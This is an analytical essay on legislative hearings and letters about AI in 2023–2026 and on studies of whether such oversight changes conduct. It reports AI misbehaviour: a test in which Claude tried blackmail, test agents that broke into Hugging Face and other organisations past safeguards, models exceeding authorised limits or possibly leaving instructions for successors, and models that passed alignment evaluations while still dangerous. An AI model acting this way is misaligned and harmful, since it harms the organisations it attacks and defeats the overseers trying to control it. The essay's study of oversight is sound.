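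Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." The Democrat Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good. But he added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders.

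Because both hearings were public, anyone can put his answers side by side.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | An agency should license the most capable models | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Standards | Government should set safety tests that models must pass | Government standards can help but are not needed, and could come too early |
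| Main danger of regulation | Slowing American companies while China advances, and burdening small developers | Slowing American companies while others build better products |
| Artificial general intelligence | "May take a long time" | OpenAI is confident of reaching it by January 2029 |

The change is partly due to the questions. Graham asked in 2023 whether AI tools should be licensed, while Cruz asked in 2025 about a process he had already called heavy-handed. Altman had also warned in 2023 about losing ground to China, and in 2025 he still accepted that there would have to be some rules. However, the California bill that Cruz gave as an example of what to avoid applied only to very expensive models, much like the licence Altman himself had proposed. Cruz said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it, and none of the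 four witnesses corrected him.

As the last row of the table shows, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono in 2023 that existing models did not need a licensing scheme, but that one would be needed as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that works at a human level in many fields. Two years later, his written statement said he expected that point to come within the current presidential term. His support for licensing had weakened by then, even though his earlier reasoning implied that it had become more urgent.

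The transcripts don't show why Altman's answers on licences changed between his two appearances. He attended the first closed forum in between, but no transcript shows what he said about licences there. He may have changed his mind for the reason he gave Schatz. OpenAI also had more to lose by the second appearance, with more than 500 million weekly users and a $500 billion plan for data centres. Or he may have suited his answers to the chair, since Blumenthal favoured an agency and Cruz favoured fewer rules. Legislators can use the transcripts to ask him about the change.

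### Anthropic before the House China committee

In June 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified to the House committee on competition with China. Most of the session was about the claim in the hearing's title, that American AI must lead. Clark testified alongside Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. The blogger thezvi described the session at length from the video in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

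This time members raised loss of control themselves. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that behave well for months before turning harmful. Clark said the way to deal with such results was to publish and study them. Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what would happen when AI systems conduct their own research. Clark replied that nobody would want a system capable of blackmail to design its successor, and that the problem urgently needed more study.

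Dunn could ask about blackmail only because Anthropic had published the test. Blumenthal likewise relied on Altman's own earlier words in 2023. Members had no internal documents, so the company that disclosed most about its failures also faced the most pointed questions about them. If that pattern holds, hearings give companies a small reason to publish less.

Clark told the committee that Anthropic expected powerful AI, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. One member then asked whether voluntary outside checks on models should become compulsory. Clark said it was too early to decide, because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. thezvi thought the answer should have been yes, since a legislature can start on a requirement before anyone has settled the details of the tests.

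Amodei had told the Senate two years earlier that new models should have to pass such tests before release. He had also said that the science of testing was in its infancy, so the two answers don't flatly contradict each other. Still, Anthropic had moved in the same direction as OpenAI, from urging a requirement to wanting groundwork first, even though it now expected the danger sooner. Clark was also milder than his chief executive about jobs. Amodei had publicly predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, but when members asked Clark about employment, he spoke of gathering data.

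Time limits cut short the committee's discussion of superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke about it but left no time for an answer. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that the United States needed an international agreement on AI, something like the Geneva Conventions, and asked Beall what it should contain. Beall began with missiles and autonomous weapons, and had just reached superintelligence when the time ran out. Although the hearing was about beating China, he had suggested in his opening statement that Washington hold narrow talks with China on some risks and on ways to verify promises, while competing with it in everything else.

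Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, used his opening remarks to announce a bill he was already working on, which would require advanced AI to comply with human values and human laws. In May, Cruz announced a bill that would let companies try out AI under relaxed rules, and he too described it before any witness had spoken. The testimony therefore cannot have prompted either bill.

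### Too friendly?

Critics of the May 2023 hearing thought the senators had been charmed. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* contrasted its warmth with the hostile hearings Mark Zuckerberg had faced. It reported that many analysts saw a high risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The transcript partly supports the critics. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job, and Kennedy invited him to recommend other people. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for private meetings that had helped guide the senators' plans.

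Marcus called the hearing in many ways the highlight of his career and thought Altman was at least partly sincere. He still feared that governments would let large companies write rules that kept out small competitors and did little for anyone else. He had seen officials meet technology executives with almost no scientists present, and he wanted independent experts to take part. The July hearing, with two professors and one executive, came closer to this than the 2025 panel of four executives.

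In 2023, Senator Hawley said that agencies usually come under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he would have preferred to let people sue the AI companies. Senator Blumenthal warned that the companies would "run circles" around any new agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

Two years later, lawmakers were again "largely friendly and deferential" to Altman, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. This complicates the charge that companies set the agenda, because the friendliness now helped the opposite policy to the one it had helped two years earlier. Cruz, the chair, chose the subject and even scolded many in the industry for foolishly supporting other senators' ideas for a testing regime and official guidance documents. It seems more likely that the chair set the agenda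 and the witnesses went along with it. This is hardly better for a committee that wants information, because it learns little about AI from witnesses who would agree with any chair.

### Better questions, and what caused them

Defenders of the hearings can point out that members learned. In May 2023 Blumenthal took a sentence about human extinction to be about jobs, but by July he was raising extinction in his opening remarks at a hearing. In June 2025 House members asked about deceptive models and automated AI research. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, called the June session the most serious discussion of advanced AI that Congress had ever held. The hearings also put claims about risk on record, so a later committee can hold the speakers to them.

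It is harder to say whether the hearings caused the improvement. Between May and July 2023, hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction, and Blumenthal had read the July witnesses' written testimony before he spoke. Either could have changed his opening. The questions House members asked in 2025 aren't evidence that the senators of 2023 had learned, because they were different people. The House members had also had two more years of news about AI, including Anthropic's published tests. The Senate hearing a month earlier had gone in the opposite direction, which does not suggest steady progress.

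It is also hard to tell whether hearings lead to bills. Committees hold hearings on subjects their members already care about, and those members are the most likely to write bills, so a bill that follows a hearing might have been written anyway. To measure the effect of hearings, a researcher would need similar committees or subjects without a hearing for comparison, and these five prominent episodes include none. The transcripts also contain no example of a company delaying or changing a model because of a senator's question, though this may have happened, since companies rarely explain such decisions.

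The hearings are more informative about where legislation got stuck. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in May 2025 that the committee had approved seven bills the year before, including one on AI standards and one on AI education and scholarships. The bills stalled at the end of the session, and she blamed Cruz for not being ready to negotiate. If she was right, they failed because the parties did not reach a deal, and more testimony from executives would not have produced one.

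## The push for sworn testimony in 2026

The hearings of 2023 to 2025 dealt mostly with what AI might do. In 2026 members of Congress had actual incidents to ask about, and many wanted company heads to explain them in public and under oath. Much of the questioning still took place in letters and informal meetings.

### Before and after the July incident

Some members were uneasy well before the summer. At the House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he did not think AI was going to kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Many members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected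 customers because it appeared to be good at getting past cybersecurity. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the session, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A roundtable suits a broad discussion like this but is a poor way to find out what went wrong inside one company.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three other organisations.

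The first responses were private. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, invited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia to his office in the last week of July. His spokesperson would not disclose the agenda (Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (2026)). On 3 August, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity jointly asked Altman for a briefing. They wanted to know how the models had got around the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)).

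State attorneys general went further the next day, telling OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) to preserve its records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. They warned that a court could sanction the company if it failed to do so and a lawsuit followed. Preserving the records would also help a later committee, which can compare an executive's testimony with internal documents only if those documents still exist.

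Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted a public session. By the end of July, Common Dreams had quoted him saying that Altman "should answer questions under oath". Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, joined his call a week after requesting the briefing, so she evidently did not think a briefing was enough.

### Three letters and forty questions

On 10 August Casar's office released three letters. In the letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, 19 Democrats, including Casar, asked for open hearings on what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation was needed to prevent a repeat. They also wanted the public to hear from independent experts, who were missing from the Senate's 2025 panel.

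The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI received 23 questions and Anthropic received 17, many of them on the same subjects. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, wrongly gave 23 as the total for both letters.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Members who signed | 29 | 22 |
| Numbered questions | 23 | 17 |
| Deadline | 24 August | 24 August |
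| Date of reply | 31 August | 24 August |
| Released the logs that members requested | No | No |

The questions were much more specific than those at the earlier hearings. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the list for OpenAI. Members asked when the company learned of the break-in and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. They also asked how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and whether any model had left instructions for later models to find. The last question asked OpenAI what it still did not know.

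One question to Anthropic, about how it interpreted its own evidence, would be hard to cover in a member's five minutes at a hearing. Anthropic had attributed the incidents to operational failures rather than badly aligned models, arguing that the models believed their internet access was simulated. In the letter that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released, members replied that the published support for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. They cited Anthropic's research finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested its explanation in any other way.

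Both companies answered, although they were not obliged to. OpenAI replied a week late and mostly referred members to already published material, including a conference presentation, a technical report and an assessment by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) told Altman on 2 September that the reply was "insufficient". The outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access and could not examine the whole period.

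Even so, the published material showed that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack, far more than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested. The company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but testing had continued both times. The letters did little to bring about these disclosures. OpenAI gave its presentation before Casar wrote, and it had its own reasons to publish a report, since the victim had announced the break-in first.

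Anthropic met the deadline but, by Casar's account, did not fully answer most of the questions. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its internal models had exceeded their limits. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs but had not made clear which models and period they covered, so members could not tell whether the three known incidents were the only ones. It did disclose that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It began its review two days after OpenAI announced its own incident.

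Some of the gaps are easy to defend. No honest company could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, as the members asked both companies to do, and raw logs might reveal security weaknesses to attackers. It is harder to see why a company could not count its known incidents or say whether it had informed a government agency. Sworn testimony is best suited to questions like these, about past facts. An executive could still promise to supply the figure later, but would have to do so in front of the committee and the press.

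After OpenAI disclosed that it had isolated the model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable runs until METR had finished an independent review. He also asked whether Anthropic would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, and gave both companies until 15 September to answer fully. OpenAI's delay is a real change in conduct, which no earlier hearing had clearly produced. The incident itself seems to have caused the delay, since Casar had not asked for it and learned of it from the company.

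### Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Congress

AI risk drew renewed attention after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic after four months. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years.

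*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in the company to speak out. This is evidence that he believed his warning, because someone who did not would have had good reason to keep the shares, but he could still be wrong about the odds.

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, though they differed about what to do. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Mark Kelly said Washington needed to wake up, while Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). This was a change of emphasis for Cruz, whose 2025 hearing was about removing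 barriers to AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a one-hour private briefing planned for 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the OpenAI incident. Curi (2026) noted in *Scoop* that Congress had already held many briefings, roundtables and hearings on AI. Cotra was the most unusual choice, because she could discuss evidence from that incident that senators could not examine themselves.

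Josh Hawley had more formal power than Sanders or Casar because he belonged to the majority and chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation into OpenAI that week and asked for detailed internal communications by 1 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, counted 16 questions from Hawley and reported that he thought it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

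Hawley also thought the outside investigators had seen too little. He and Casar agree on few other subjects and reached this criticism independently, which makes it less likely that the complaint was simply partisan. Hawley's letter also drew on warnings from two people inside the industry, Coxon and Hubinger, to support an inquiry, just as Casar had drawn on the companies' own disclosures.

### For and against a hearing

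Supporters of hearings argued that companies had decided what to disclose about their own failures, that the written replies left gaps, and that only a committee could press for answers while voters watched. This argument is strongest for the factual questions the companies left open. It is weaker for the question Coxon raised, whether AI will cause extinction, because witnesses can only offer a forecast, even under oath.

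Republican leaders showed little urgency. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies and played down his own role. President Donald Trump said he was not worried that AI would lead to human extinction. In the Senate, Commerce Committee members were negotiating a bill that OpenAI supported, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared it would let the industry police itself.

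After Coxon's announcement the House had only four more days in session before the November election, and Johnson intended to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. A hearing would also have competed with other business for members' attention. Nathaniel Moran, who in 2025 had asked about automated AI research, now urged "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", and said the country needed AI to flourish.

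Reluctance came from Democrats as well as Republicans. One senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. This member supported a special committee on AI, partly because it "would be a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject in depth. The remark is unusually direct evidence that hearings place demands on staff time. A committee whose staff know little about AI must either use scarce hours to prepare or rely on the witness to explain most of the subject.

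Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, which Lieu had also suggested to Democratic leaders. It might reduce that burden by giving one group of staff time to specialise. A few members privately disliked the idea because existing committees might lose some of their authority over AI. Most people Solender spoke to thought the proposal had wide support.

### The New York City Council calls former insiders

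On 5 October the New York City Council held a public hearing with witnesses who had recently worked at frontier developers, a kind of witness Congress had mostly lacked. The council met as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. It rarely issues subpoenas, but it subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, while Coxon came voluntarily.

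Coxon said that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that extinction could follow. By the end of his time at Anthropic, he was trying to automate his own work, and he believed AI could nearly do it. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at the companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. That last claim is more useful to legislators than the forecast, because they could ask each company what share of its code a person reviews and whether that share has fallen.

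Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that companies may not know when their safety work has failed. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems without really designing them. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a model behaves as intended.

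If he is right, an executive could truthfully tell a committee under oath that a model had passed its tests, and even hand over the results, while the model was still dangerous. Penalties for perjury would not solve this problem, so members would need to ask what the tests could have detected, and would probably need an independent expert to judge the answer.

Turner gave the most easily checked account. He had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon, which he said placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. A committee could call the people Turner named and request the document. Turner also put the chance of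 an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

A subpoena can help even critics who are willing to testify. A former employee who has promised confidentiality can cite the legal order as the reason for speaking. The order also makes it harder for an employer to portray the testimony as a personal campaign.

Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. These four leading developers therefore kept building a technology without being able to tell legislators how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. A council deciding whether to regulate might reasonably find that more informative than another prediction. The failure to answer does not show that the companies were hiding something, because an honest company may well have no reliable figure. Coxon's and Turner's numbers are also personal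 judgements.

The council had called the hearing to consider a package of AI bills that its speaker, Julie Menin, had already proposed. The testimony therefore did not prompt the bills, but members heard it before they decided on them, which made the hearing more useful than one with no proposal to discuss. It is also less likely that the hearing took the place of legislation, because members were considering the bills at the same time.

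### Canada's ethics committee

The Canadian House of Commons ethics committee took evidence on AI early in 2026. Its witnesses included David Krueger, Anthony Aguirre and Tegmark, outside critics of the frontier developers who could not testify about those companies' internal records. The session was therefore better suited to discussing policy than to investigating a company.

Tegmark proposed a sequence of rules, beginning with child safety. He told the committee that about 95 per cent of American Republicans and Democrats agreed on the need to act on child safety. He called them the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. A child safety law would establish that AI companies, like firms in other powerful industries, must convince independent, government-appointed experts that their products do more good than harm. In his answer, published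 on openparliament.ca, he said legislators could then extend the same requirement to systems that might help terrorists make biological weapons or might overthrow a government.

Casar wanted to start small with hearings to uncover facts, while Tegmark wanted to start with an easily passed law to create a precedent. Tegmark's plan depends on legislators taking the second step. The displacement problem arises here too, because a government that had protected children from chatbots might decide that it had dealt with AI. Loss of control has no comparable group of recent victims to keep it on the agenda.

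### Jensen Huang in private and in public

Huang faced the most searching questions put to a technology chief in 2026, which were about exports of computer chips to China. Nvidia designs chips that many companies use to train AI models, but it was not under investigation for losing control of a model. His two appearances in December are still useful for comparing a closed interview with a public hearing, because he gave both in the same week.

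Earlier, in June, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had invited Huang to answer questions under oath about whether Nvidia's chips reached the Chinese military. He declined and offered lawmakers a tour of the company's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. He later had a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* that he could not find "even an hour" for public questions.

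By late November, Republicans also wanted answers about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore-based company called Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Nvidia had just reinstated Huang as chief executive with Trump's support, and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked who in the government had weighed in on the decision. Republican chairs in both chambers questioned Huang despite Trump's backing. The contrast with Warren's invitation suggests that the decisive change was the majority's willingness to act.

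Three House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors on 1 December. Viviani (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's marathon House interview leaves lawmakers unconvinced* that the session lasted 12 hours and that Huang left without comment. This was a transcribed interview, which produces a written record but is normally voluntary. The committees had arranged to question Nvidia's general counsel the following day. Separate interviews let investigators compare two people's accounts before either has heard the other's in public, and a long session gives investigators time to go through documents one by one.

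Two days later Huang testified under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. He told its chair, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board. Voters learned these things the same day, but they still knew little of what he had said in the longer House interview.

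Senators also spent part of the public questioning on Huang's character. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Warren tried to move the discussion away from his private life. She said in her opening statement that the main questions were how he had profited by endangering national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

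Huang's prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), shows how a careful witness can limit the effect of an oath. He wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China. To prove that sentence false, a prosecutor would have to establish what Nvidia believed about a customer and what Huang believed about Nvidia, and evidence that chips reached China would not be enough. Questions about particular shipments, warnings and meetings are harder to answer with such wording.

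He also announced that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer, set up a board committee to oversee export controls, and introduced technology to detect smuggling. Public scrutiny may have encouraged these changes, but the company also faced government inquiries and possible legal trouble, so they cannot be credited to the hearing alone. An AI developer might similarly improve its testing before its chief executive had to describe it on television. If so, part of a hearing's benefit would come before it began, and the transcript would not show what caused the improvement.

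The two sessions do not show which format uncovers more, because only the Senate's was public, but they suggest a sensible order for an inquiry into a frontier developer. Committee staff could first interview engineers and safety researchers in private, using the test logs. The chief executive could then explain in public any contradictions and any decisions that only the head of the company could have made.

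Witnesses will still negotiate over the format. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to a closed interview after the Banking Committee had expected him at a public hearing on 10 December. The committee authorised a subpoena anyway, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* that senators also wanted to question Nvidia's board, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

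### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. They will then decide whether to hold the hearings that Casar, a fellow Democrat, requested. They will also control subpoenas, since a Senate chair who cannot get the senior Republican's agreement can usually win a committee vote instead. The Huang hearing suggests that some Republicans will co-operate anyway, at least when the subject is China.

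*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the many investigations Democrats have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, announced a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Chuck Schumer promised to investigate Huang, other Nvidia executives and wrongdoing by the administration. Gallego wanted to know who had traded Nvidia shares before the company announced Huang's return.

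These promises concern exports, money and political influence. AI companies and policy have their own category on the list, and in September Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said AI should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress. But the Nvidia investigation gives members a scandal and a well-known witness, and it will compete with an inquiry into loss of control for the same staff and hearing days. In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to create the select committee, which might allow the two subjects to be handled separately.

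Trump will still be president, so a strict AI law would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. If such a law has little chance of passing before 2029, hearings would do little to displace it, which strengthens the case for holding them. But the difficulty of passing a law also makes it easier for a company to attend a hearing and change nothing.

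## Statistical studies of hearings and surveys of the public

The transcripts of AI hearings show what witnesses said, but not what the companies would have done if nobody had questioned them. Political scientists have tried to work this out for other kinds of hearing by comparing hundreds or thousands of cases. Most of these studies are about government agencies and presidents, and only a few are about companies.

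### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Committees tend to pick subjects that are already in trouble and in the news. Suppose a company normally has about four serious incidents a year. One year it happens to have eight, and a committee summons its chief executive. The next year it has four again. The hearing seems to have halved incidents, although the company would probably have returned to four anyway. Similarly, OpenAI decided to hold back its largest training run after the Hugging Face break-in, although no hearing had taken place. If there had been one, people might well have credited it with the decision.

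The bias can also make hearings look useless, if committees pick the problems that are hardest to solve. Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar, gives an example in *Congress in the Administrative State*. In January 2002 an inspector criticised the US road-safety agency for several failings in carrying out a law on defective tyres. Members of Congress took up two of them at a hearing. The agency soon built the first part of an overdue database of defects, but more than two and a half years later it still had no valid rule on tyre-pressure warnings. Members ignored two other failings. The agency fixed one by having its analysts check each other's work, but the other, cost overruns, continued.

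So the agency fixed one of the two problems that got a hearing and one of the two that did not. We can learn little from this about the effect of hearings, because asking eight analysts to review each other's work is much easier than writing a technical regulation for the car industry. A fair comparison would use problems that differ only in whether they got a hearing.

### Do agencies change after a hearing?

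Feinstein looked for such pairs among 14,431 agency failings between 1991 and 2012. He took the failings from inspectors' reports, lists kept by Congress's audit office, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within twelve months and whether the agency drew criticism on the same subject in the year after that.

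He then matched each of the 5,202 failings that got a hearing with a similar one that did not. Both came from the same two-year Congress and the same subject area, out of 42. He also matched them as closely as he could on nine other factors, including the politics of the agency and the committee and the number of critical editorials.

Failings recurred 33.3 per cent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 per cent of the time without one. The article reports the relative reduction, 18.5 per cent; the absolute difference is 7.6 percentage points. Congress therefore avoided about one repeat for every 13 failings it held hearings on. For the most politically prominent failings, the estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent and no longer statistically significant. An AI hearing would probably belong in that group.

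Matching can account only for measured differences. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure how much a failing mattered to donors or whether it was a legislator's pet cause. He also did not directly measure how easy it was to fix, which mattered so much in the tyre case. If members prefer problems that an agency can solve quickly, so that they can take credit, hearings will look more effective than they are. The outcome measure is also indirect, since a failing counts as resolved when critics stop mentioning it. But the comparison also misses any benefit from agencies behaving better because they fear a hearing that never happens.

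Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, avoided some of these problems by choosing an outcome that auditors measure in dollars. Improper payments are payments an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefits paid to a fraudster. They came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Both parties want fewer of them, and the subject attracts little grandstanding. The study covers the fiscal years 2000 to 2021 and uses, in simplified form, this equation:

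*improper payment rate = agency's usual level + effect of the year + b × (hearing this year) + g × (years since the last hearing)*

The agency's usual level accounts for some agencies always doing worse than others, and the effect of the year accounts for anything that affects all agencies at once, such as a new law. The remaining comparison is between how much agencies improve after their officials testify and how much agencies whose officials did not testify improve. The key number, *g*, was about −0.1 percentage points a year for whole agencies and −0.17 for individual programmes.

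These effects are small. A federal highway programme made improper payments of $697 million in 2021, or 1.41 per cent of its spending. Ban and Hill calculate that a typical hearing would save about $99 million of that. Despite two decades of hearings and five statutes, the average rate of improper payments across audited programmes rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021.

Ban and Hill checked whether committees had picked agencies whose rates were already changing, and found that changes in the years before a hearing did not predict which agencies Congress would call. The timing also makes this kind of selection less likely, because auditors measure each year's payments only afterwards, so a committee is always reacting to old figures.

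The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A version of the model that compares average rates before and after a hearing gives a drop of 1.5 percentage points, equal to almost nine years of progress for a programme improving by 0.17 points a year. Another version excludes agencies that have already had a hearing from the comparison group, because including them is a known source of error in such studies. Its estimates are very imprecise and show no sign of a substantial effect. Longer hearings and hearings with more agency witnesses did not clearly work better.

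Recorded improper payments rose in the year of the hearing before they fell. Ban and Hill think this was because agencies had started looking harder for errors. Similarly, if a committee questioned an AI developer about models that exceed their limits, and the company then reported more such cases, the hearing might have worked.

### What British governments do with committee advice

British select committees end their inquiries with recommendations, which researchers can count. Meg Russell and Benton, of University College London, studied the work of seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 insiders. According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, the government accepted around 40 per cent of recommendations, and a similar proportion were implemented.

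This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the recommendations asked for little. Around 40 per cent called for a small change or for the government to continue existing policy, and only about a fifth concerned flagship policies. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*, a third of the recommendations for significant change were implemented. That is still a lot for bodies that cannot compel ministers to act. But a success rate has no comparison group, and some of these changes would have happened without the committees.

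Acceptance is an even weaker measure, because a department can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. Departments formally accept nearly 90 per cent of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, according to an article on the blog of LSE, a London university. An AI executive can likewise agree with a senator that outside testing is a good idea without arranging any.

The insiders thought that the committees had their main influence before any report, because ministers and officials increasingly asked themselves how a decision would look if a committee examined it. If the insiders are right, both the British success rates and the American comparisons leave out much of the benefit. But bad decisions that were avoided are very hard to count, and the insiders work in the system they were assessing.

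### Investigations and public opinion

Hearings might also have an effect by changing voters' opinions. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, collected 3,507 congressional hearings on alleged misconduct in the executive branch between 1953 and 2006 and compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating. Twenty hearing days in a month, compared with none, lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points. In their model, 86 per cent of any change in approval carries over to the next month, so about half of the drop would remain after four or five months. The 9,761 hearings they classed as routine oversight, with no specific allegation of misconduct, had no effect on approval.

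The selection problem here is that Congress prefers to investigate presidents who are already unpopular. Kriner and Schickler dealt with it by using the number of days Congress was in session. Congress holds more hearings when it sits for more days, and the number of days depends on things like the electoral calendar that have little to do with the president's popularity. If approval falls in months that have more hearings only because Congress was sitting, low approval cannot have caused the hearings. The method fails if a sitting Congress hurts the president in other ways, which seems possible because members in Washington also give hostile speeches and block bills.

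This method cannot separate the effect of an investigation from that of the scandal behind it, so they also ran an experiment. In April 2011, 1,167 American adults recruited online read a short mock news story about greenhouse gas rules that the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing under President Obama. Some read only this, while others also read the same two charges, attributed to different sources, that he had abused his regulatory powers and that the rules could raise energy prices.

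| Source of the charge | Approved of Obama |
|---|---|
| No charge | 48% |
| "Some political observers" | 47% |
| Republican-led House committee | about 42.5% |
| Democratic-led Senate committee | about 40% |

The charge had no detectable effect when it came from unnamed observers, but it hurt Obama when a committee was investigating it. The effect was only borderline significant for the Republican committee. Democrats did not respond to the Republican investigation, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all responded when a Democratic committee investigated him. The sample had a median age of 28, Republicans were underrepresented, and respondents gave their opinion immediately after reading the story.

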